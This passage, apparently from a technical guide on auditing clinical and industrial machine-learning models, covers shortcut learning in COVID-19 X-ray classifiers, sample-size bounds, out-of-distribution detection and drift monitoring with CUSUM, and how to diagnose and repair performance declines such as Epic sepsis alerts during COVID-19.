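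Using data from one hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

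### COVID-19 models and the markers on X-rays

In 2020, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another. A model can then predict the diagnosis in such data from any feature that reliably distinguishes the two sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final journal version 2021) to see what such models learn.

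DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets, trained models on each, and tested them on both. The first dataset combined 408 images from publications and websites, most of them positive, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the region around Valencia in Spain, but its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images still came from separate collections.

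| Training data | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Web and NIH images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia images | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The models trained on web and NIH images lost about half of their advantage over chance, and those trained on the Valencia images lost more. Simpler models had the same problem. The researchers considered whether the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently, because one relied on laboratory tests and the other on published images that probably showed clear signs of disease. They relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

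Saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the images and the position of the shoulders. To test whether the markers affected the model's output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size hardly ever had as large an effect. The swap is much stronger evidence than a saliency map because it shows how changing the marker affects the output. However, the published example covers only one pair of images.

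Even the external results of 0.76 and 0.70 may be too high. In both datasets, positive patients were positioned differently from negative ones, so a model could use the same shortcut in each. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about chest drains, which hospitals everywhere use. A test at a new hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, so an auditor also needs targeted tests.

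Later work suggests that how people assemble the data matters most. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that networks trained on combined datasets had a precision of 0.94 to 1.00 on their own data but only 0.10 to 0.61 on other datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one specific shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive Valencia images that DeGrave and colleagues had paired with negatives from elsewhere. However, a clean result from these networks rules out only the shortcuts they are designed to detect.

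In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify likely shortcuts before anyone trains a model.

### Underspecification

Suppose two models each get 90% of X-rays right at the hospital where they were developed. One relies on the lungs, and the other on a marker that happens to agree with the diagnosis 90% of the time. At a hospital where the marker has nothing to do with the diagnosis and half the patients are ill, the first model still gets 90% right and the second gets 50%. Nobody could have chosen between them from their scores at the original hospital.

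This is called underspecification. The training data and test score don't determine which of several very different models training will produce. It can happen even when developers follow the same instructions, because training a neural network involves random choices. DeGrave told Physics World that a published set of instructions could lead to "a whole range of models", which is why the team trained and audited hundreds.

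In their results, the standard deviation of AUROC across repeated training runs on the web and NIH images was 0.006 when the models were tested on the same dataset and 0.04 when they were tested on the Valencia images. For models trained on the Valencia images, it was 0.003 on the same dataset and 0.05 on the other. Some of this difference arises because scores close to 1 have little room to vary, and because each run used a different random split of the data. Still, a developer who picked the run with the best internal score would have been choosing between nearly identical scores, with little idea which model would work best elsewhere.

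An auditor can check whether a model relies on shortcuts or on true signs of disease by testing it on cases where the two point to different answers, such as pneumothorax patients without chest drains. Each retrained copy needs the same tests, because it may rely on different features even if its average score hasn't changed.

### The kidney-injury model

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. In 2019, Tomašev and colleagues presented a model, developed with the AI company DeepMind, that warns of it up to 48 hours ahead. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, most of whom were men. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* gives an AUROC of 0.921 for the 48-hour warning and reports that the model predicted 55.8% of in-hospital episodes. Another review, *Artificial intelligence and predictive models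 for early detection of acute kidney injury*, reports that the model raised two false alerts for every correct one.

We can learn very little about performance in women from these averages. If women had 5% of the episodes, a model that caught 58% of episodes in men and only 15% in women would still catch about 56% overall.

Researchers at the University of Michigan later rebuilt parts of the model and tested it on patients with a more even balance of men and women. The university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that the model works but needs some adjustment. Because the researchers trained the rebuilt model themselves, they tested DeepMind's method and did not perform a strict external validation of its original model.

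Veterans also differ from other patients in much more than sex. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, tested a different kidney-injury model across six health systems and found that performance was likely to drop when the model moved between systems, because their patients had different risk factors. A lower score at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a model fails women. To find out, the auditor must compare women with men within each hospital. Such comparisons need more than one site, and *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, a more recent multi-centre study, notes that external validation of these models is still limited.

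### How much a clean result proves

An auditor may test a small group and find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

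| Cases without an error | Upper bound, exact | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After 30 cases with no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. A single error in 30 cases raises that upper bound to about 15%. If the hip-fracture model had got all six abnormal hips right, its true error rate on abnormal hips could still have been as high as 39%. The same calculation gave the 55% lower limit on sensitivity for a fault detector that catches five faults out of five.

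To measure how many sepsis cases a model misses in a group, the auditor needs 30 patients from that group with sepsis. If 3% of the group's patients develop sepsis, finding 30 takes about 1,000 patients from the group. If the group makes up 5% of admissions, the hospital has to go through about 20,000 admissions. Several X-rays of the same patient don't count as separate cases, because the model will probably make the same mistake on all of them.

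Random sampling is a slow way to study rare groups. At the rate in the Adelaide test set, it would take 2,000 images to find 30 abnormal hips. An auditor could instead search hospital records for patients with Paget's disease and test the model on their X-rays. This gives a good estimate of the error rate within the group, but the auditor must leave these patients out of the overall average because they would be overrepresented.

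### Searching many groups

Testing more groups increases the risk of finding a failure that isn't real. If a model works equally well for everyone and an auditor tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, on average one group will appear to do badly. The chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k groups. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. Only the first two are within their limits, which are 0.0025 and 0.005, so the auditor flags two groups instead of the five that would be flagged without correction.

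Corrections like this also make it easier to miss a real failure in a small group, where p-values are rarely low. When a missed failure could kill someone, it makes sense to use a loose standard for the first search and treat the results as suspicions. Liu and colleagues take this view and advise confirming any suspicion on a large enough sample. That sample should include only patients whose data weren't used in the search.

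Software can now do much of the searching. KAISEN, a recent tool, compares error rates between groups defined by race, sex, age, insurance, housing and other characteristics, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested the tool on artificial data for 16 diseases, with differences between groups that they had built in. Whether the tool found a difference depended less on how large the difference was than on how it compared with the smallest difference the tool could detect in a group of that size. An audit report should therefore give the smallest detectable difference for each group, because readers may otherwise assume that a group with too few patients to test has no problem.

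KAISEN also looks for the cause of a difference, such as the model's reliance on inputs that stand in for race or income. It classified all 144 cases correctly when the researchers specified the right inputs to examine. When they specified the wrong ones, it recognised none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and it gave no warning of a problem. These results come from artificial data, so they don't show how often this would happen in a hospital. But an auditor can test for it by adding a known failure, such as lower scores for sick patients in one group, to a copy of the test data and checking that the tool finds it.

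## Monitoring inputs and performance during use

A test describes a model only as it was at the time, so once the model is in use, its operator has to keep checking separately whether each input is unfamiliar, whether the inputs as a whole have changed, and whether performance has fallen. Software can do the first two checks as soon as the data arrive, but performance can't be measured until the outcomes are known.

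Unfamiliar individual inputs, changes in the inputs as a whole, and drops in performance often occur separately. An X-ray of a hip deformed by Paget's disease is unfamiliar even in a month when the X-rays as a whole look much as usual. An ageing patient population changes the inputs as a whole, but each patient's data may still be familiar and the model may still perform well. New criteria for sepsis can lower performance without changing the inputs. Some monitoring software reports a single "drift score", and an auditor should find out which of these three it measures.

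### Confidence and distance in feature space

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score and flags those beyond a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class c:

confidence(x) = max P(c|x), taken over all classes c

If a model gives an X-ray a 97% chance of showing a fracture and a 3% chance of not showing one, its confidence is 0.97. The detector flags inputs on which confidence is low.

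Other detectors measure distance. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates the class probabilities from them. Write f(x) for the features of input x, μ_c for the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together within a class. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

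D(x) = min (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), taken over all classes c

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions in which the training data hardly vary. Suppose there is one class and two features with a correlation of 0.95, like load and fuel flow in the turbine. An input that is two standard deviations above average on both features has a D of 4.1. An input that is 1.5 below average on one and 1.5 above on the other has a D of 90, although it is closer to the average in the ordinary sense. (This is the T² of the fault detectors with every direction kept.)

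### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither confidence nor distance scores measure what users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the model does not clearly favour one of its known classes, and a large distance means that the input has unusual features. Training a model to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what an aeroplane looks like, so it may classify one as a dog with high confidence.

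Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs that are ambiguous. In the researchers' tests, confidence-based scores separated photographs of new classes from familiar photographs showing several objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Hospitals also have many ambiguous cases, such as patients whose fever after surgery may or may not be caused by an infection.

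The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Combining the two scores helped on only some datasets. Training the model on examples of unfamiliar images improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Larger models did better, but performance rose slowly with size. On the hardest dataset, a simple classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC, even when it used the largest model's features. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as error that no detector using those features can avoid, though a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

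Faulty tests can make a detector look worse than it is, but they probably don't explain much of what Li and colleagues found. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but the data used to fit the detector also contained memos, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After the memos were removed from that data and the model was retrained, the AUROC was 0.911. However, when Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for this mistake, only one showed signs of it, and that pair was already known to be hard. Balachandran's corrected tests also support Li and colleagues, because a classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar class still beat every detector that had none.

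Researchers also disagree about what hospitals need. Li and colleagues point out that it's often better for a model to cope with images from a new scanner than to flag them. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that medical training data are often too scarce for that, so detecting the change may do more good. A hospital that buys a finished model can't make it cope better, so even a detector that doesn't measure quite the right thing may be worth having if it works well enough on medical images.

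### Results on medical images

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 23 detectors on medical and industrial images. The medical images were tissue samples, surgical videos and brain scans, and the industrial images were mostly of grain and other foods. The table gives average AUROCs for four detectors.

| Detector | Needs unfamiliar examples | Medical | Industrial |
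|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | No | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | Yes | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| PRISM | No | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The researchers' own method, PRISM, joins features from early and late layers of the network into one list, then multiplies a Mahalanobis distance by a squared prediction error like the one used in fault detection. The multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance did best on medical images, but it needs examples of unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer. The best weights vary greatly with the examples chosen, and a hospital can't collect examples of a problem it hasn't seen yet.

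Confidence also did badly in other studies. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.77 to 0.81 for confidence and 0.91 to 0.95 for Mahalanobis distance, when the familiar slides showed lung cancer and most of the unfamiliar ones showed cancers of other organs. Gutbrod and colleagues found a case where confidence was higher on unfamiliar images. Their model, which identified instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper" and 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments operating on pigs.

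Distance-based detectors can perform well on average yet miss unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the several-layer detector separated tissue samples almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports an even larger gap for one distance-based detector. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted about 1% of images from other fields, but 81% of images of new classes from the same field. An auditor should therefore test a detector on unusual patients scanned with the hospital's own equipment, because it may flag images from a new scanner and still miss an unfamiliar disease.

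Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, PRISM caught 79% of unfamiliar medical images. If five of a department's 1,000 weekly images are unfamiliar, a detector with these rates would flag about four of them along with about 50 familiar images, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

The detector also needs a new test whenever someone retrains the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks that had the same architecture but different training, and found that a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors worked on it. Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input would miss the model's errors on familiar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing a system on unfamiliar inputs and misclassified familiar ones together,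 because the two are mixed in use.

### Changes in the inputs as a whole

To find out whether the inputs as a whole have changed, the operator compares a recent batch with a reference batch. In their paper on the dashi library, Fernández-Narro and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2,

JS distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x))

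The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the lactate result was missing for 10% of patients last year. The distance is 0.03 if it is missing for 12% this month and 0.22 if it is missing for 30%.

Two ordinary months will differ a little by chance, and more so in a small hospital, so no particular distance is dangerous in itself. The operator should first calculate the distances between past months when nothing was wrong. The number of comparisons also matters, as it does in a search through many patient groups. Testing 115 inputs every week at the 5% significance level would produce about six false warnings each time.

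Such comparisons can reveal a problem before it affects any recorded outcome. At Clalit Health Services, which insures and treats about half of Israel's population, a monitor flagged a shift that staff traced to a new laboratory test kit. Like the more sensitive troponin test described earlier, a new kit can change the results even when patients are no sicker.

It is harder to show that a change in inputs predicts a fall in performance. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tried to do so with the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. They trained models to predict death in hospital on each year's data from 2008 to 2019, and tested every model on every year. Based on their inputs, the years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital adopted a new edition of the international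 diagnosis codes. This grouping was significantly associated with the years in which the models performed alike. The match is encouraging, but it is based on 12 yearly batches and one large change in the inputs, and the dates in the records could be off by a year.

Inputs can also change without affecting performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) examines a model that identifies common findings in chest X-rays. When images from COVID-19 patients began to appear, the model's AUROC stayed about the same, so a hospital that monitored only performance would have missed the change. A comparison based on the model's outputs did detect it. Detection in these experiments depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient characteristics had changed.

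The AUROC stayed steady because the model remained about as good at detecting the findings it was built for. But the model couldn't report COVID-19 because it had no label for it, so a radiology department would still want to know that a new disease had arrived.

### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four systems in one large healthcare organisation over the 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended uses during that time. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D uses CT and MR images to predict whether a patient will have a bad outcome within 30 days.

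| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A hospital that checked only AUROC would have reacted months late to System A's worsening calibration. In the system's first six months, AUROC fell by 0.01, which could easily be chance, while the calibration slope dropped from 1.01 to 0.88. The slope later reached 0.71, so the differences in log-odds between patients' predicted risks were about 1.4 times too large.

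Kopanitsa concludes that calibration generally fails before discrimination, but System D doesn't fit this pattern well. Of the four systems, it had the largest drop in AUROC (0.07) and the smallest drop in calibration slope. In the first six months, its AUROC had already dropped clearly while the 95% confidence interval for its slope still included 1, so an operator should monitor both discrimination and calibration.

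Kopanitsa then looked for factors that changed along with the calibration slope. In System A, the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher. The corresponding drop was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for changes in patient demographics, though the demographic result could be chance. In System D, the slope was most strongly linked (0.37) to changes in which inputs were available. The inputs increasingly missing from Systems A and B were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes.

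A log from a Swiss intensive care unit shows how a model can underestimate risk when its data are old. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction by BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under two hours to more than 22 hours, the predicted risk fell, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff could not have discovered this, because a low score does not trigger an alarm.

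The log also confirmed a staff complaint about alarms just after admission. Of all BEACON's alarms, 16.5% came in the first hour, when doctors are already paying close attention, so the unit stopped sending those alarms to doctors. An auditor should check that the operator keeps such a log, with the inputs, output, time and model version for each prediction, so that people can later reconstruct what the model received.

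Kopanitsa's study covers one organisation and four unnamed systems, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. It was observational, and each system had at most about 24 monthly values. If missing data and miscalibration both grow steadily over two years, they will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa's combined model of all four systems allows for a trend over time, which reduces this problem, but other changes in the hospital could still explain the correlation. The study also left out systems that were often retrained or given new thresholds, so it doesn't show how the performance of well-maintained models changes over time. Still, counting missing and late inputs takes little work, and the BEACON log gives a plausible reason why they matter.

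### The CUSUM rule and label lag

Weekly results vary by chance, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that are too small to stand out individually. Let z be the difference between this week's value and its expected level, in standard deviations. The operator updates two sums each week:

S⁺ = max(0, previous S⁺ + z − k)

S⁻ = max(0, previous S⁻ − z − k)

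The rule gives an alarm when either sum exceeds the limit h. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps small chance deviations from adding up. Resetting negative sums to 0 prevents a long run of low values from delaying the response to a later rise.

For a sepsis model, z can measure the difference between the actual and predicted numbers of cases. If a hospital has 1,000 patients a week with an average predicted risk of 4%, it should see 40 cases a week, with a standard deviation of about 6. In the table, k = 0.5 and h = 5, and patients' actual risks start to exceed the predictions in week 3.

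| Week | Sepsis cases | z | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 37 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 49 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 46 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 52 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 46 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 43 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 52 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 49 | 1.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No single week was more than two standard deviations above the expected level, so a rule that triggers an alarm only when one week is beyond three standard deviations would not yet have triggered one. That rule would take 44 weeks on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 10 for CUSUM.

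These times start when the outcomes arrive, so they exclude label lag, the delay between a prediction and the outcome needed to check it. In Kopanitsa's study, label lag was one to three days for System A, three to 14 days for System B and two to eight weeks for System C. The last column below adds eight weeks for label lag.

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Average weeks to an alarm | With eight-week label lag |
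|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | – |
| 0.5 | 38 | 46 |
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |

With weekly data and a label lag of eight weeks, the warning for a shift of one standard deviation comes after about 18 weeks. System C makes roughly 1,000 predictions a week, so it would have made about 18,000 by then. The operator can apply the same rule to the share of missing inputs, which has no label lag, and get a warning for a shift of the same size eight weeks sooner. That warning can't establish that performance has fallen, but it is a reason to check.

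Detection takes much longer at a small hospital. In the example above, one standard deviation is an excess of about 15% over the predicted number of cases. With 100 patients a week instead of 1,000, the same 15% excess is only 0.3 standard deviations, and CUSUM takes about 100 weeks to detect it. Several small hospitals that use the same model could pool their results, but this would make it harder to detect a problem at only one of them.

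An average of 465 weeks between false alarms is nearly nine years, but an operator who runs 20 independent charts will get one about every 23 weeks on average. These figures assume that the weekly values follow a bell curve and don't depend on each other. Flu seasons violate that assumption, so it makes sense to run the rule on a few past years first and count the alarms.

### Outcomes that the alerts have changed

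Outcomes can give a misleading picture of a model's performance even when they arrive quickly, because clinicians act on its alerts. In the earlier example, a sepsis model is used on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. The model correctly flags 80 of them and raises 90 false alerts. Suppose doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in half of the 80.

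| | Nobody acts on alerts | Doctors act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged cases | 80 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

The model is exactly as good as before and has helped prevent 40 cases of sepsis, but its measured performance is much worse. An operator who took these numbers at face value might switch it off.

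Alerts can also make a model look better, as when they prompt the orders that define a Sepsis-3 case. The BEACON log recorded more laboratory testing after alerts. System A predicts transfers to intensive care, and the ward team that sees its scores helps decide on those transfers. If a high score leads the team to transfer a patient, the prediction comes true partly because the model made it.

This feedback makes Kopanitsa's results harder to interpret, because preventing bad outcomes in high-scoring patients weakens the relation between score and outcome, which lowers the calibration slope. The slope fell by 0.30 for both A and B, the systems whose scores are meant to prompt ward staff to act, and by 0.17 for C and 0.14 for D. Part of the decline in A and B could therefore be due to staff preventing bad outcomes. But A and B also depend more on fast-changing inputs such as vital signs,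 so late data could equally well explain the difference. Kopanitsa acknowledges the feedback but did not model it.

No current method fully distinguishes real shift from the effects of the model's own use. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls for new methods to do this, and warns that updating a model on data affected by its use may remove the signals that made it useful. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a laboratory system whose output had influenced the human classifications later used to retrain it, and suggests testing new versions on independent data that people have reviewed. A hospital can also compare current results with those from its silent trial, or from wards that have not started using the alerts. Withholding alerts from some patients at random would give the cleanest comparison, but this is hard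 to justify if staff already believe that the alerts save lives.

### Falling back to conventional control

If monitoring suggests that a model has failed, the operator needs another way to do the job. Industrial plants usually have one, because their conventional control systems worked before anyone added machine learning.

Google's data centre cooling is an example. In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment, which human operators checked and applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind, 2018) describes a later version that controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and chooses the actions expected to use the least energy while staying within safety limits.

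The model's actions go through several checks before they reach the equipment. The software discards actions if it has low confidence in its predictions about them. It checks the rest against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits. If the learned controller breaks a safety limit or an operator chooses to take over, control passes to the conventional rules already on site. Google also kept the controller within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some energy savings for reliability. The savings were about 12% at first and about 30% after some months.

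This arrangement doesn't require anyone to know why the model failed. The local limits apply to the action, so they can stop a dangerous instruction even if the detector of unfamiliar inputs misses the problem. Label lag is short, because sensors soon show whether the building is getting too warm. An auditor should ask when staff last practised the switch, under what load, and whether the conventional system can take over without a sudden jump in settings. The fallback also needs maintenance, because its rules may be out of date if the learned controller has been running the plant for years.

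If a hospital switches off a sepsis model, nurses and doctors have to screen patients themselves, as they did before it was installed. This takes staff time, and they lose the habit if they come to rely on alerts. Before a hospital switches the model on, it should decide who can switch it off, what result would justify doing so, and who will screen patients while it is off.

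## Finding the cause of a decline and choosing a repair

When monitoring shows that a model's performance has declined, its operator needs to find out why before changing it. Suppose a hospital's laboratory feed breaks and lactate results stop arriving. If the developers retrain the model on recent records, it will learn to make predictions without lactate, and it may fail again once someone repairs the feed. Checking the feed first would let them fix the fault there and leave the model unchanged.

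### The order of diagnosis

It makes sense to check the data pipeline, equipment and software first, then the case mix (the mix of patients or operating conditions), and then the relation between inputs and outcomes. Checking the pipeline takes little work and doesn't require outcomes. An engineer can compare codes, units, missing values and software versions from before and after the decline began. A pipeline fault can also look like a change in patients, as when troponin tests seemed to become rarer at the Mayo Clinic. The relation between inputs and outcomes comes last because nobody can check it until the outcomes are known.

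*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar order. Staff first work out whether a change began in the data pipeline, the software that runs the model or the application that uses its output, because a different team usually maintains each. The team responsible for that part then looks for a step whose output changed although its inputs did not. They ask whether the outside world has changed only if they find no internal cause. The proposal is still untested, and it allows for cases where nobody can determine the cause.

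The choice of repair depends on the cause of the decline. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) list common causes in hospitals and repairs for them. If a hospital adopts new diagnosis codes that staff can't map to the old ones, the developers have to retrain the model. If a disease becomes more or less common, recalibration may be enough. A new definition of the disease will probably require retraining or a redesign.

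### Splitting a decline between its causes

Suppose a sepsis model used to misclassify 14% of patients and now misclassifies 27%. In the old records, 80% of patients were on the wards, where the error rate was 10%, and 20% were in intensive care, where it was 30%. Now half are in intensive care, and many patients' lactate results are missing.

To estimate the effect of the new case mix, an analyst can reweight the old records, whose outcomes are known. Each record gets the weight

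w(a) = P_now(a) / P_old(a)

where a is the patient's group. A ward patient counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a patient, and an intensive-care patient as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The reweighted error rate is 20%, so the new mix on its own adds six percentage points.

To estimate the effect of the missing results, the analyst deletes lactate from the old records as often as it is missing now, fills the gaps the way the live software does, and runs the model again. Suppose the error rate stays at 10% on the wards but rises to 40% in intensive care.

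| | Old case mix | New case mix |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate feed working | 14% | 20% |
| Lactate feed faulty | 16% | 25% |

With both changes reproduced, the expected error rate is 25%. Until outcomes for current patients arrive, this is the analyst's best estimate of current performance. If the outcomes then give an error rate of 27%, the extra two percentage points could come from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, an undiscovered fault, or chance.

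The fault lowers performance by two points with the old mix and five with the new one, so the share of the decline attributed to it depends on which change the analyst considers first. Shapley values, a common solution, average over the possible orders and here assign 3.5 points to the fault and 7.5 to the mix. But a hospital deciding whether to fix the feed needs to know how much performance would improve now, which is five points.

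Reweighting assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risks as before, and that the old records include every kind of patient the model now meets. Records from 2019, for example, can't show how a model performs on COVID-19 patients, however they are weighted. The analyst must also base the weights on inputs that the fault has not affected. To reproduce a fault, staff must know that it exists and whom it affects. If the feed fails mostly for the sickest patients, deleting results at random will give the wrong estimate.

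*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when an analyst assumes the wrong cause. Its example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because subscribers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because software fails to match them to their listening records, which doesn't. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

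| True cause | Assuming no change | Assuming users changed | Assuming a recording fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records not matched | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only when its assumption is right. When both causes are present, assuming no change gives a better estimate than either method.

Leest and colleagues therefore combine reweighting with reproduced faults. On 12 public datasets with missing data, their estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The error was 2.5 points with reweighting alone, 2.7 with reproduced faults alone and 3.4 when they assumed no change. However, they had introduced the faults themselves, and in the main tests they assumed that staff had identified them. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates got worse.

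In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, Leest and colleagues also found that the most visible fault was not always the most harmful. In week 6, software failed to find a large share of users' profiles, but repairing this would have helped little. A change in how the software labelled payment methods did more damage. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have lowered F1, because the model would have missed more people who were about to leave. An operator would probably still want current data, but should check the threshold after refreshing it.

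### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported getting too many alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which had ranked patients poorly even before the pandemic. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the committee that oversees clinical AI there made the decision.

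Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

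Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing, but this can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953/6,634), and the number of alerts would not have risen. The 410 extra alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from the model's response to a new disease.

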